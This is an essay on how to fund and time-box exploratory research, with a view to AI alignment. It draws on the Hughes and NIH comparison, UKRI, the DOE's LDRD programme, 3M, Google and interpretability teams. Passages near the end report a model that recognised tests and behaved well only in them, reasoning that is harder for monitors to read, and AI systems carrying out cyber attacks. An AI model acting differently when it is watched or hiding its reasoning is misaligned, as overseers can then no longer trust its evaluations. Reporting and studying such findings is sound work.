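Researchers have to believe that failure will be tolerated. Manso describes how Bank of America turned 25 branches into test sites and paid for experiments from a central fund, so that failures would not hurt the budgets of the divisions that ran them. The bank gave the team running the experiments a target failure rate of 30 percent. In the first year only 10 percent failed, and the team's leader explained, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." The bank's executives considered raising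 the target to 40 percent.

An alignment funder can copy the tolerance for early failure much more easily than the reward for late success. Since it may never learn whether the work reduced risk, a large prize for late success would go to whatever work looks successful. Manso offers a partial solution, which is that the better an employer can observe what an employee is doing, the more it can pay for the activity instead of the result. A funder can usually tell whether a researcher has tried something new, even if it can't tell whether the attempt made AI safer.

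### Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but told him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. NIH funded the application anyway, and Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third project. It earned him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007. By his own account, NIH would have stopped funding him if he had not produced strong data in time.

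Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* and then examine what scientists do when exploring is less risky. They compare scientists who depended on NIH with investigators appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. A standard NIH grant pays for a specified project, typically for three to five years, and a failed project is hard to renew. Hughes usually appoints a scientist for five years and lets her change direction at any time. If it does not renew the appointment, it funds her for two more years while she seeks other funding. At each review she submits only her five best papers, although the median investigator has published 25 since being appointed.

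In practice, Hughes treats early failure much as Manso's model recommends. Hughes ended 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review and 28 percent at the second. A scientist's output had no detectable effect on the chance of renewal at the first review but a clear effect at the second.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, in the same fields and at similar institutions. They estimated each scientist's chance of a Hughes appointment from factors such as gender, type of laboratory, NIH funding and the number of highly cited papers from the scientist's own lab. They then dropped 49 people who had no good counterpart in the other group and gave the remaining prize winners more weight the more they resembled Hughes investigators. A prize winner with an estimated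 50 percent chance of appointment counted 19 times as much as one with a 5 percent chance. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

| Papers published per year | Change, without weighting | Change, with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | +19% | +39% |
| Among the most cited 25% | +24% | +31% |
| Among the most cited 5% | +34% | +55% |
| Among the most cited 1% | +44% | +97% |

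The effect is largest for the most cited papers by either method. Azoulay and colleagues prefer the weighted figures because the two groups may have been on different paths before the appointments. But the 97 percent figure is very uncertain. Given its standard error, the data are compatible with anything from about 23 to 215 percent.

Hughes investigators also published about 35 percent more flops than the controls. Azoulay and colleagues define a flop as a paper that ranked below the scientist's own least-cited earlier work. They take the difference as evidence of riskier research, since a foundation that merely picked brilliant people should not get more failures. But Hughes investigators published more papers of every kind, and that could account for most of the extra flops. Under the same weighting, their total output was about 26 percent higher and their flops were 31 to 37 percent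 higher.

The topics of the papers are better evidence of exploration. After their appointments, Hughes investigators used newer keywords than the controls did, and their vocabulary overlapped about 10 percent less with that of their earlier work. A wider range of journals cited their papers. NIH reviewers also gave Hughes investigators' grant applications worse scores than the controls' applications. The reviewers may have disliked unfamiliar work, but scientists with secure funding may also have put less effort into their applications.

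For three years after the appointments, the Hughes investigators and the control group produced about the same, and the control group may even have been slightly ahead. The Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder who compared the groups in an early review, at year three, would have concluded that the freedom had no effect.

#### Were they simply better, or richer?

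A selection panel chooses Hughes investigators, who before their appointments had published an average of 8.5 papers in the most cited 1 percent, against 3.7 for the prize winners. Weighting can correct for differences in the data like this one, but not for what the panel learns by reading a scientist's plans. If the panel could spot people who were about to branch out, those people might have branched out without Hughes. Azoulay and colleagues say they cannot rule this out but think it unlikely, because similar panels had chosen the control group and scientists could not apply to Hughes themselves. Scientists whom Hughes had narrowly rejected would have made a better control group, but the team had no list of them.

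Hughes investigators had generous research budgets but did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. Papers per dollar is a poor measure if good ideas are scarce, since extra money cannot then buy many more of them. Still, anyone designing a reserve within a fixed budget needs to know whether $1 million does more as flexible funding than as project grants, and this comparison does not settle that. It also cannot separate the effect of freedom to change topic from the effects of longer appointments or better feedback, because Hughes provided all of them together.

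The feedback would be hard to reproduce on a larger scale because it takes up the time of elite scientists from outside Hughes. Azoulay and colleagues warn that its quality might fall if the programme grew. They also studied only scientists of exceptional promise, so their findings may not apply to an alignment fund that gives six months' pay to someone with no publications.

### Block grants and programmes for high-risk work

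Many countries have a much broader kind of flexible funding, in which the government gives each university a block grant to spend as it chooses. If freedom alone produced originality, papers funded by block grants should be more original than those funded by competitive project grants.

Jian Wang, You-Na Lee and John Walsh tested this in Japan and found the opposite on average (*Funding Model and Creativity in Science*, 2018). Papers from competitive grants were more novel than block-funded ones, but only for high-status researchers, particularly senior researchers and men. For junior researchers and women, block-funded papers were more novel. One plausible reason is that reviewers accept an odd proposal from a famous professor but reject the same proposal from someone unknown. On this evidence, an alignment funder would gain most by reserving money for newcomers, because selecting by track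 record gives it to the people who need it least.

*Funding, Evaluation, and the Performance of National Research Systems* (2018), by Ulf Sandström and Peter van den Besselaar, compares countries by how many more highly cited papers each produced for each percentage increase in its research funding. The efficient systems tended to combine generous block funding with rigorous evaluation after the research was done. The less efficient ones controlled research more tightly beforehand, through either competition for project grants or powerful university managers. This is consistent with the case for assessing impact later, but it is a correlation across a small number of countries that differ in many other ways, and highly cited papers are again the measure of success.

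Other funders keep competitive selection but tell reviewers to favour risk. The European Research Council, for example, has described its purpose as funding high-risk, high-gain research. Reinhilde Veugelers, Jian Wang and Paula Stephan examined its decisions in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research?* (2022) and found that applicants with a history of unusually novel papers were less likely to win than other applicants, mainly among those early in their careers. Reviewers looking for bold research may therefore still choose familiar work, so a funder can't assume that a programme is paying for exploration because it is labelled that way.

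### What counts as curiosity-driven?

In April 2026, the British government began a much larger test of whether a protected budget stays protected. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, started dividing most of its budget into "buckets", one of which is for curiosity-driven research. According to UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*, this bucket gets £14.5 billion of the £38.6 billion that UKRI will spend in the four years to 2030, or about 38 percent.

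UKRI's *2026 budget allocations* lists two main components. One is competitive grants for projects that researchers propose themselves. Since 2020, applicants for UKRI grants have not had to submit a separate plan for achieving economic and social impact. The other is block grants that English universities can spend as they choose. The size of these grants depends largely on a periodic assessment of each university's past research. In the 2021 assessment, a quarter of the score was for impact outside academia, so a university whose earlier research had no visible use gets less money.

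Rathbone (2026), in *‘High-level mapping’ and past comparisons*, objected to UKRI's description of all this money as curiosity-driven. Rathbone is deputy executive director of the Campaign for Science and Engineering, which lobbies for British research. He pointed out that universities can spend their block grants on work unrelated to curiosity, so one can say at most that the government does not direct the spending. Patrick Vallance, then science minister, replied that splitting the block grants into categories would not be worth the effort.

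Depending on the definition, UKRI can report that it reserves 9 percent, 38 percent or more than half of its funding for curiosity-driven research. Rathbone puts the competitive grants alone at £815 million in the first year, rising about 2 percent a year before inflation to £866 million in the fourth. They total about £3.3 billion, which is less than a quarter of the bucket and 9 percent of UKRI's budget. Using a different breakdown, which UKRI gave to a parliamentary committee, Rathbone puts curiosity-driven research at over half of total investment.

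An alignment fund could stretch its definition in the same way. If it promised a tenth of its money to undirected research and then counted every interpretability grant, it could meet the target without funding anything new, since many of those grants already come with an explanation of their expected impact. A stricter rule would count a grant only if the researcher did not have to provide that explanation. An auditor could check this from the application form.

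#### The ring-fence under pressure

UKRI's protected line has already come under some pressure. In October 2026, the prime minister promised £1 billion of UKRI's existing money to leading regional clusters of research and industry. The science minister told a committee of MPs that this would "clearly" not come from discovery research (Salmon, 2026, *Where will the £1bn for world-leading clusters come from?*). Officials suggested they would redirect money from the buckets for government priorities and innovative companies.

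A week later, the government announced further cuts to departments' capital budgets, which include research spending. Coe (2026), in *The Budget*, estimated that UKRI's parent department would have around £1 billion less over four years, and did not expect it to be clear where the cuts would fall until the 2027 spending review. UKRI calls its published budgets only a guide. The minister's assurance covered one transfer and does not bind anyone in future cuts.

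Ring-fencing a total budget does not protect any one field within it, and it does nothing about costs that rise faster than the budget. Particle physics and astronomy have fared badly even though the line as a whole is protected. The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), which funds both fields as part of UKRI, reviewed its future projects in 2026, citing rising cost forecasts. *Future of UK physics threatened by 'ruinous' funding cuts* (Banks, 2026) reports that cuts at UKRI led to the cancellation of several significant international projects. By November, astronomers and physicists were warning of a "spiral of decline" in universities (*UKRI's 'move fast and break things' attitude 'damaging system'*, Times Higher Education, 2026).

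### ARIA's separate budget and its seed grants

Britain also has an agency devoted to risky research, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA makes its own funding decisions, so its projects do not compete with UKRI's for the same budget. Its funding will rise from £220 million to £400 million a year by 2029–30, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade*. That will be about 4 percent of UKRI's budget.

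Most of ARIA's work is high-risk but directed. A programme director picks a broad area, chooses an ambitious goal within it and funds teams to pursue that goal, so each team's work has to fit a plan. ARIA's seed grants are closer to an exploration budget, because they fund ideas that fall within a director's broad area but outside the programme, and these ideas don't have to serve the director's goal. In its 2024 calls, ARIA offered up to £500,000 for each idea.

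This is an attractive model for an alignment funder, because the seeds can test assumptions that the main programme depends on. It also gives the director a conflict of interest, since a successful seed may show that the programme was a mistake. A funder could avoid this by letting someone else choose the seeds. Hughes investigators took four or five years to pull ahead, and if ARIA's first seeds take as long, they would be hard to judge before about 2029.

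## Does protected time inside a mission-driven lab pay off?

Unlike Hughes investigators, who work at universities and have no product to deliver, safety researchers at an AI company work alongside teams with deadlines. The company could use any time they spend on undirected research for other work. The closest large public parallel is the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, which design nuclear weapons, run particle accelerators and develop energy technology. Their Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) programme reserves part of their budgets for projects they choose, most of which their staff propose. The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) puts the programme's cost at $1.01 billion for 2,648 projects, or 4.25 percent of the 17 laboratories' cost base.

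### A charge on other work

Each laboratory raises its LDRD money by adding a percentage charge to its other work, including work for outside customers such as the Pentagon. The money goes into a single pool, so the managers who pay the charge can't keep it for their own projects. In 2000, a House of Representatives committee complained that this put LDRD in a "completely protected funding category" at the expense of everything else, and wanted the department to request the money openly each year. The laboratories still raise it through the charge.

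Congress has limited the charge since 1991 and has often changed the limit.

| Fiscal year | Limit on LDRD |
|---|---|
| 1991 | At most 6% |
| 2000 | At most 4% |
| 2001 | At most 6% |
| 2006 | At most 8%, but projects must now pay overhead |
| 2014 | At most 6%, and projects still pay overhead |
| 2016 | Weapons laboratories: at least 5% and at most 7% |
| 2018 | Weapons laboratories: projects no longer pay overhead |

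The cut in 2000 affected only some laboratories. GAO's *National Laboratories* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors, shows that LDRD spending at nine laboratories fell from $280.6 million to $197.3 million in one year. The three weapons laboratories had been close to the old limit, and their spending fell by 36 percent. Idaho's fell by more than half, probably because Congress had also banned the use of environmental clean-up money for LDRD. The other five had been below 4 percent all along, and they spent $60.0 million before the cut and $60.1 million after it.

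Whether projects had to pay overhead, meaning costs such as administration, mattered almost as much as the percentage limit. When Congress made LDRD projects pay overhead in 2006, it raised the limit from 6 to 8 percent so that the laboratories could still do as much research. In 2014 it lowered the limit to 6 percent but kept the overhead charge. If 8 percent with overhead had been equivalent to 6 percent without it, the new limit was equivalent to only 4.5 percent, a quarter less than in 2001, although the official figure was the same. An AI company that reserved a tenth of its compute for exploration would have to decide similar questions, such as whether failed runs and idle chips count towards the tenth.

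*DOE Lab-Directed R&D Program Praised in Official Review* (Ambrose, 2017) quotes the head of LDRD at Los Alamos, who noted that Congress had never before set a minimum for LDRD spending at weapons laboratories. The minimum is now in the U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs*. It made little immediate difference because these laboratories were already spending more than 5 percent, but it protects the reserve from a future director who wants the money for something else.

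A maximum on exploratory spending can work well if the people who control the money also need what it buys. In 2025 the weapons laboratories spent 5.6 percent of their cost base on LDRD without needing a minimum, while the other 14 laboratories spent 2.9 percent. The National Science Foundation's programme officers left most of their 5 percent allowance for exploratory grants unspent. The likely reason for the difference is that weapons laboratories use LDRD to recruit. Universities do not teach nuclear weapons science, and new staff have to wait for security clearance, so the laboratories offer them open research in the meantime.

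### How much of it is undirected?

Staff usually begin with a short proposal. Panels of scientists and managers invite those with the best ideas to submit full proposals and give presentations, the laboratory's leaders make the final selection, and the department checks each project before work starts. Projects can normally last up to three years. ASCAC's *Subcommittee on LDRD Review Final Report to the Committee* (2017), written by outside scientists who advise the department, describes, at a minimum, quarterly spending checks and a mid-year progress check. A laboratory can stop a project that misses its milestones.

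Most of this research is directed. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory scored proposals partly on uniqueness, quality and the strength of the team, but gave the most weight, 35 percent, to relevance and impact. According to ASCAC, the laboratories also considered whether a project could realistically grow into a large programme for the department. Projects were therefore assessed for impact before they were funded, though by the laboratories instead of an outside funder.

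Los Alamos National Laboratory's *FY25 Annual Progress Report* gives the clearest breakdown of where the money goes.

| Type of project | Spending | Who sets the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Directed research | $81 million | Laboratory strategy |
| Exploratory research | $57 million | Staff |
| Director's initiatives | $49 million | Senior leaders |
| Postdoctoral, early-career and research-centre projects | $27 million | Mixed |
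| Mission foundations | $13 million | A list of mission problems |

The exploratory projects, which Los Alamos calls its most important channel for purely bottom-up creativity, get a quarter of the LDRD money, or 1.4 percent of the laboratory's cost base. Even these must bear on at least one of the laboratory's missions, though the link can be loose. One postdoctoral project, for example, studies how neutrinos interact with atomic nuclei, a subject far removed from warhead design. For such projects, the requirement is close to the weaker rule, which asks only for a plausible link.

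Only a quarter of the Los Alamos figure of about 5.5 percent is free research, so a company that reserved the full 5.5 percent for free research would be setting aside four times the share that Los Alamos does.

### Who does the counting?

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *LDRD Performance Metrics* combines the 2025 results of the three weapons laboratories and the Nevada test site. It credits LDRD and its Nevada counterpart with 37 percent of the sites' peer-reviewed papers and 50 percent of their patents, and says that the two programmes supported 59 percent of postdoctoral researchers. These are large shares for about a twentieth of the budget. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Program Value* claims that LDRD contributes far more per dollar than any other programme there "by almost any measurement".

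The laboratories produce these figures themselves, for a programme they have to defend in Congress, and they count LDRD involvement generously. Los Alamos counts a postdoctoral researcher as supported by LDRD if she charges a tenth of her time to it. The laboratory also reports that 90 percent of its staff elected as fellows of the American Physical Society in the past ten years had LDRD experience. One of them is Larry Hill, an explosives expert whom the society honoured in 2025. His work at the laboratory goes back 33 years, but he first took part in an LDRD project in 2016.

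A figure like 90 percent means little without knowing what share of comparable scientists who were not elected had also worked on LDRD. The nearest available figure comes from GAO's *Federal Research* (2016), which found that 16 percent of staff at the weapons laboratories charged at least an hour to LDRD in 2015. But that figure includes staff who aren't scientists, and it covers only one year of careers that may last thirty.

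The comparison between papers and budget has a similar problem, because much of a weapons laboratory's budget pays for classified work, manufacturing and maintenance that are not meant to produce journal articles. LDRD spent $227 million at Los Alamos in 2025 and got credit for 38 percent of the laboratory's unclassified papers. Los Alamos does not report the total cost of its publishable research, but if it were $600 million including LDRD, then LDRD would account for 38 percent of both the spending and the papers, making it as productive as the rest.

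Los Alamos National Laboratory does, however, publish enough to compare recruitment. The totals below combine its annual figures for 2021 to 2025, counting each researcher once for every year at the laboratory.

| | Supported by LDRD | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral researchers | 2,092 | 1,310 |
| Hired as permanent staff | 248 | 212 |
| Hired per 100 researchers per year | 12 | 16 |

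The laboratory presents the 248 hires, 54 percent of the total, as a success for the programme. But 61 percent of its postdoctoral researchers had LDRD support, so these researchers were less likely than the others to be hired. This does not show that LDRD hurts recruitment, because researchers on the laboratory's main programmes may have had jobs waiting for them, and some of those on LDRD might never have come to Los Alamos without it. In the combined 2025 figures for the weapons laboratories and Nevada, LDRD supported 59 percent of the researchers and 65 percent of those hired, a small difference in the other direction.

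LDRD looks better on citations. LDRD-supported papers from Los Alamos in 2021 have about 28 citations each, compared with 21 for the lab's other papers from that year. Livermore found a similar advantage for papers published from 2003 to 2016, but neither laboratory adjusted for field. If LDRD funds more work in fields where scientists cite each other a lot, its papers will get more citations even if they are no better.

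#### What the reviewers checked

Outside reviewers have mostly examined how the laboratories run LDRD. For its 2001 report, GAO picked 25 projects at random from five laboratories and found that all 25 met the department's guidelines. It also found that some laboratories reported more than a dozen measures of success and others only five, so neither Congress nor the department could readily judge the programme's overall value. Laboratory managers told GAO that success stories were often the best measure, because basic research can take a long time to prove useful.

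The 2017 ASCAC review was much more enthusiastic. It called LDRD essential, endorsed its long-term impact and suggested that it might deserve more money. The evidence came largely from visits to four laboratories, which presented their best work. Most laboratories had not yet measured long-term impact systematically. The review found no consistent method for tracking what happened to projects after five years, and asked all the laboratories to start tracking this.

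The review's most impressive example is Jennifer Doudna's 2008 LDRD project at Berkeley on CRISPR, the bacterial DNA sequences that led to a method of editing genes. But Doudna was also a Howard Hughes investigator at the time, so she had flexible funding from two programmes. We can't tell from this example whether she would have made her discovery with only one of them, or with neither.

Ruling out unworkable ideas may be a more important benefit. Some LDRD projects showed that an idea would not work, and the reviewers argued that this saved the department from starting large programmes that would have been hard to stop. The laboratories' headline figures leave out this value of information because programmes that were never started produce no papers or patents.

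The laboratories could make a much better comparison than any of these. They score many proposals numerically, so they could compare what scientists did after narrowly winning or narrowly missing LDRD money. Unlike the team that studied Hughes, the laboratories should have a list of the near misses.

### 3M's 15 percent rule

Unlike LDRD, which reserves money, some companies have reserved staff time. Since about 1948, 3M, the American manufacturer of tapes and abrasives, has let its technical staff spend up to 15 percent of their time on projects they choose. William Coyne, who ran its research in the 1990s, said in a 1996 lecture that the number was almost meaningless. He said that some people used much more than 15 percent and some used none, and that the important thing was that staff knew they had some slack. There is no reliable figure for how much time people took.

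3M's protected-time rule deserves only part of the credit for the Post-it Note, the product usually credited to it. Spencer Silver discovered the weak adhesive in 1968 while working on an assigned project to make strong ones, and for years 3M had no use for it. In 1974 Art Fry, who wanted a bookmark that would stay in his hymn book, began using his protected time to develop one with the adhesive. The notes went on sale across the United States in 1980. 3M's other famous story, in which Richard Drew invented masking tape after his boss told him to stop, dates from the 1920s, before the rule existed.

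The rule came under pressure after James McNerney arrived from General Electric as chief executive in 2001. *At 3M, a Struggle Between Efficiency and Creativity* (Brian Hindo, BusinessWeek, 2007) describes what followed. McNerney cut about 8,000 jobs and introduced Six Sigma, a method for removing variation and waste from a process. He extended it to the research laboratories, where researchers had to report on the commercial prospects of their ideas at an early stage. The share of sales from products less than five years old fell from a third to a quarter, and McNerney's successor relaxed the system for researchers.

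3M kept the 15 percent rule during these years, so the case suggests that protected time can lose its value while the policy stays in place. It is weaker evidence that losing exploratory time caused the fall in new products. Post-it Notes took twelve years from adhesive to national launch, and a loss of early ideas in 2002 would mostly show up much later than 2007, though delays to products already in development would show up sooner.

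There is some evidence from outside 3M. In *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002), Mary Benner and Michael Tushman studied paint and photography companies over two decades and found that as companies adopted more process management, a larger share of their patents built on knowledge they already used. This is a correlation, but it fits the complaint that efficiency systems favour work with predictable results.

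### Google's 20 percent time

In their 2004 letter to prospective shareholders, Google's founders wrote that they encouraged employees, "in addition to their regular projects", to spend 20 percent of their time on whatever they thought would most benefit the company. They credited the practice with early versions of Google News and of AdSense for content, which places advertisements on other people's websites. They also said that most risky projects fizzle out.

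Gmail does not belong on the list, though it often appears there. Its creator, Paul Buchheit, told Harry McCracken for *How Gmail Happened* (Time, 2014) that Google had assigned him to build an email product. In 2006 Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice-president, said that half of the products launched in the second half of 2005 had begun in 20 percent time. As with LDRD, the figure came from the organization itself, and outsiders could not check it.

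Google staff used much less of their 20 percent time than the name suggests. Laszlo Bock, who ran Google's personnel department, wrote in *Work Rules!* (2015) that use had risen and fallen over the years and stood at about 10 percent when the company last measured it. He did not say whether that meant a tenth of employees or a tenth of the available time. Mayer told staff at Yahoo that Google's 20 percent time was really 120 percent time, because people did it on top of a full job.

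In 2013 Christopher Mims reported in Quartz that Google's 20 percent time was "as good as dead". Former employees told him that engineers now needed their manager's approval, and that managers had a reason to refuse because Google judged them on their teams' productivity. Current engineers then told him that they needed no permission, although they too described the time as extra work. These accounts come from a handful of people at a very large company, and practice probably varied from team to team.

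### Why the time disappears

A manager's incentives explain most of this. If ten engineers each take a day a week, the manager loses the work of two people. If the company ranks managers by output and lets them veto this time, a sensible manager will do so. Under LDRD, the manager pays the charge whether or not anyone on the team wins a project, so refusing saves nothing. Bank of America's central fund for branch experiments, which Manso described, worked in much the same way.

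Free hours are also much less useful without money or equipment. An exploratory project at Los Alamos gets about $350,000 a year, which can pay for salaries and materials. In the 1980s, 3M added similar funding, called Genesis Grants, for ideas that its business units had turned down. Suppose the researcher with the uncertainty project works at an AI company and has one free day a week. Her six-month project would then take two and a half years, and if she has to ask a product team for compute, that team can effectively block it.

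Finally, LDRD funding normally stops after three years, so a successful project has to find a sponsor. Livermore asks for an exit strategy with each proposal, and ASCAC wanted other laboratories to consider doing the same. This helps good ideas survive, but a researcher who must name a future sponsor at the start will choose a project that some sponsor already wants, which is part of what protected time is meant to avoid. Los Alamos has a better arrangement for its riskiest ideas, paying about $150,000 for a twelve-month "seedling" that tests the most uncertain part of an idea. A laboratory could ask for the exit strategy after that test, when the researcher has results to base it on.

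These conditions fit the histories of a few well-known organisations, but none of them comes from an experiment. An organisation that met them all might still get little from its protected time.

### Free research time for AI safety staff

There is very little public evidence from AI safety. No large AI company or nonprofit alignment lab appears to have published how much time its safety researchers may spend on undirected research, or how much they actually spend. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have recommended time-boxes for exploration, but these apply to individual projects and do not reserve a share of each researcher's week.

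The best-known reserve in the field was for compute. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far, over four years, to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. The promise was meant to reserve compute inside a company with strong commercial reasons to use it elsewhere, though it was not an exploration budget because the team had a stated goal. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to that amount and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests.

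The promise did not specify how much compute the team would get each year, so the company could fall behind for months without clearly breaking it. LDRD is much harder to neglect this way because financial officers certify each laboratory's spending and the department sends Congress a table of the rates every year. An AI company could likewise publish the share of compute it reserved for its safety staff's undirected research and the share they used.

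## How long should an alignment project explore before it must show a use?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team limits exploration within a single project. The team wants every project to face a practical test at some point. Researchers who are following their curiosity can put the test off, but they must set its date before they start. The team adopted this rule after giving up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It had also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into readable parts, and the usual measures of progress had shown little about whether the tool was useful.

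### Focused and exploratory projects

A focused project begins with a theory of change. The researchers use it to pick a "North Star", a goal that would make the world better prepared for very capable AI. They then choose a proxy task, which can be measured on today's models and should track progress towards that goal.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, in which the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern in its internal activity that went with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The theory of change is that developers need to measure how well aligned future models are. The North Star is to stop models from acting differently during tests, and doing this for Sonnet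 4.5 was a proxy for doing it with later models that matter more.

An exploratory project starts without a proxy task. The researchers choose what the team calls a robustly useful setting, one that looks worthwhile on several theories of change, and explore it. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda mentions reading transcripts from the training of Google's Gemini 3 to look for odd behaviour. The team prefers new and neglected settings because there is more left to find in them. It does not count toy models or very small language models as robustly useful settings, because their quirks may not carry over to advanced systems. Anyone who wants to study those models needs a more convincing North Star and proxy task.

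This research still has some direction, since the team wants at least one somewhat plausible story about how the work would help. The researcher has to justify the setting she works in, but not the particular question she asks.

### The procedure

The team first sets how long the exploration will last. During that time researchers can ignore proxy tasks, but every few days they should stop to ask what the main idea is and whether they have been sidetracked. They then look for a proxy task on which their findings make a difference, ideally with help from someone outside the project. If they honestly try and can't find one, the team takes that as a bad sign about the project. Researchers who still want to continue can have one extension of fixed length, but the team advises against a second.

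The proxy task can be modest. It may be a prediction that changing one part of a model will have a certain effect, and the researchers may choose it after the fact to suit what they found. This standard is lenient, because anyone who has looked at a model for two weeks can think of some prediction that comes true. In the uncertainty project, a fair task would be to use the internal signal to predict which answers to 500 new questions are wrong, then compare the result with asking the model how sure it is. Using new questions rules out a lucky fit to the old ones. The comparison matters because the team has often seen elaborate methods lose to simple ones.

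Internally, the team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, a target it calls ambitious. The limit applies to each approach, so a researcher can spend a year on one hard problem if she keeps trying new approaches. She can also continue with the same approach if she sees signs of progress, as long as she makes a deliberate decision to do so. Nanda and colleagues accept that some research, such as developing new model architectures, gives slower feedback and needs longer. They often encourage less experienced researchers to start with a tentative proxy task on the first day, which the researchers can replace after a few days of exploring.

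### How much can two weeks reveal?

The right length depends on how soon a good direction produces signs of success. Suppose a direction has a 10 percent chance of working. If it works, the first sign takes two weeks to appear on average, and is equally likely to appear in any week if it hasn't already. After two weeks without a sign, the chance that the direction works has fallen to 4 percent. If the average wait is instead 26 weeks, as it might be in theoretical work, two weeks without a sign lower the chance only to 9.3 percent, so a review at that point would have almost no new evidence to use.

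A researcher who gives up on one direction also has to start another. Suppose she always has a new one that is just as promising, but needs s weeks of reading and setting up before she can begin. Let p be the chance that a direction works and m the average wait for a sign if it does. The time-box T that gives her the most discoveries per year solves

e^(T/m) − 1 − T/m = s ÷ (m × (1 − p))

With p at 10 percent, the answers are as follows.

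| Average wait for a sign | Weeks needed to start a new direction | Best time-box | Share of working directions it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1 | 1.8 weeks | 59% |
| 2 weeks | 4 | 3.1 weeks | 79% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 7 weeks | 24% |
| 26 weeks | 4 | 14 weeks | 41% |

The inputs are invented, but the first row is a reasonable guess at quick experiments on existing models, for which a two-week limit is about right. In the last row, a two-week limit would miss 93 percent of the directions that work and produce discoveries at about half the rate of a 14-week limit. Even 14 weeks is well short of the 26 weeks a good idea takes on average to show promise, so a theorist with plenty of other ideas should often give up on one before then.

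She does not need to know p precisely. As long as p is small, it hardly changes the answer, because the next direction is as unlikely to succeed as this one. The answer depends much more on her having another direction to try. Somebody with one promising idea and nothing to replace it should persist for much longer.

### Doing the most informative task first

A researcher can also make a short time-box more useful by reordering her work. *Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) argues that people usually begin an uncertain project with its easy parts, when they should begin with the parts that give them the most information per hour. If a project needs all its tasks to succeed, time spent on the easy ones is wasted when the hard one fails.

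Take two tasks, A and B, which take times T_A and T_B and succeed with probabilities p_A and p_B. Starting with A takes T_A + p_A × T_B on average, since the researcher reaches B only if A works. Starting with B takes T_B + p_B × T_A. Comparing the two, A should come first if

(1 − p_A) ÷ T_A > (1 − p_B) ÷ T_B

so the researcher should start with the task that has the higher chance of failure per week. Steinhardt points out that comparing every possible order soon becomes impractical as tasks are added. Fortunately the same ratio gives the best order for any number of independent tasks, because swapping two neighbours that are out of order always saves time. This assumes that the researcher learns whether a task has failed only when she finishes it. Steinhardt's second method treats failures as something that can turn up at any moment, at a steady rate for each task, and puts the task with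 the highest rate first.

Suppose the uncertainty project has three parts.

| Task | Weeks | Chance of success | Chance of failure per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and label several thousand questions | 3 | 95% | 1.7% |
| Build a display that overseers can read | 6 | 80% | 3.3% |
| Check on a small sample that the signal tracks truth and not rare words | 2 | 40% | 30% |

If the researcher works from the easiest task to the hardest, she spends an average of 10.2 weeks before the project succeeds or fails. If she starts with the check, then builds the display and collects the questions last, the average is 5.4 weeks. The chance that everything works is 30 percent either way. At a two-week review, she would have only part of a dataset to show if she had started with the easiest task, but if she had started with the check, she would have the result of the step most likely to end the project.

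Steinhardt says he made little progress for over a year before he started working this way, and then finished a project every four months on average. This is one person's account, and he adds that other changes helped. The rule also requires a list of tasks with rough odds. A researcher on a focused project can write that list, but one who is still working out her question often can't.

He also points out in his essay that people tend to confuse a general approach with one particular way of carrying it out. This applies to the two-week limit. If two weeks of work fail, that is evidence against what the researcher tried, but usually much weaker evidence against the idea behind it.

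### Lindsey's team at Anthropic

Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic, which had five people when DeepMind's researchers wrote about it, is guided more by curiosity. It starts with a strange behaviour or an interesting question, such as what makes up the "assistant" character a model plays. The team then tries every tool it has until it understands what is happening. It can often turn the finding into something that helps with a practical task. Lindsey finds such tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

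Nanda and colleagues call this team unusually successful at exploration and think it has good reasons to relax their rules. They expect this to be true of few of their readers. A funder who agrees has to work out which applicants are the exceptions, and will probably rely on track record, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

It is hard to tell from the published examples which team has the better method. DeepMind's post uses the Sonnet 4.5 work as an example of both a focused project and Lindsey's way of exploring. Its success can be described as following directly from a theory of change, or as the result of a lot of open-ended experimentation with a model that had started to detect when it was being tested.

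A year later, the Anthropic team had changed how it chooses problems. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to work mainly on a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully. It now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science on how models think and generalise. One reason is that overseers rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, and newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in serious ways, including cyber attacks on real people and systems, and someone needs to find out what the model was "thinking" at the time.

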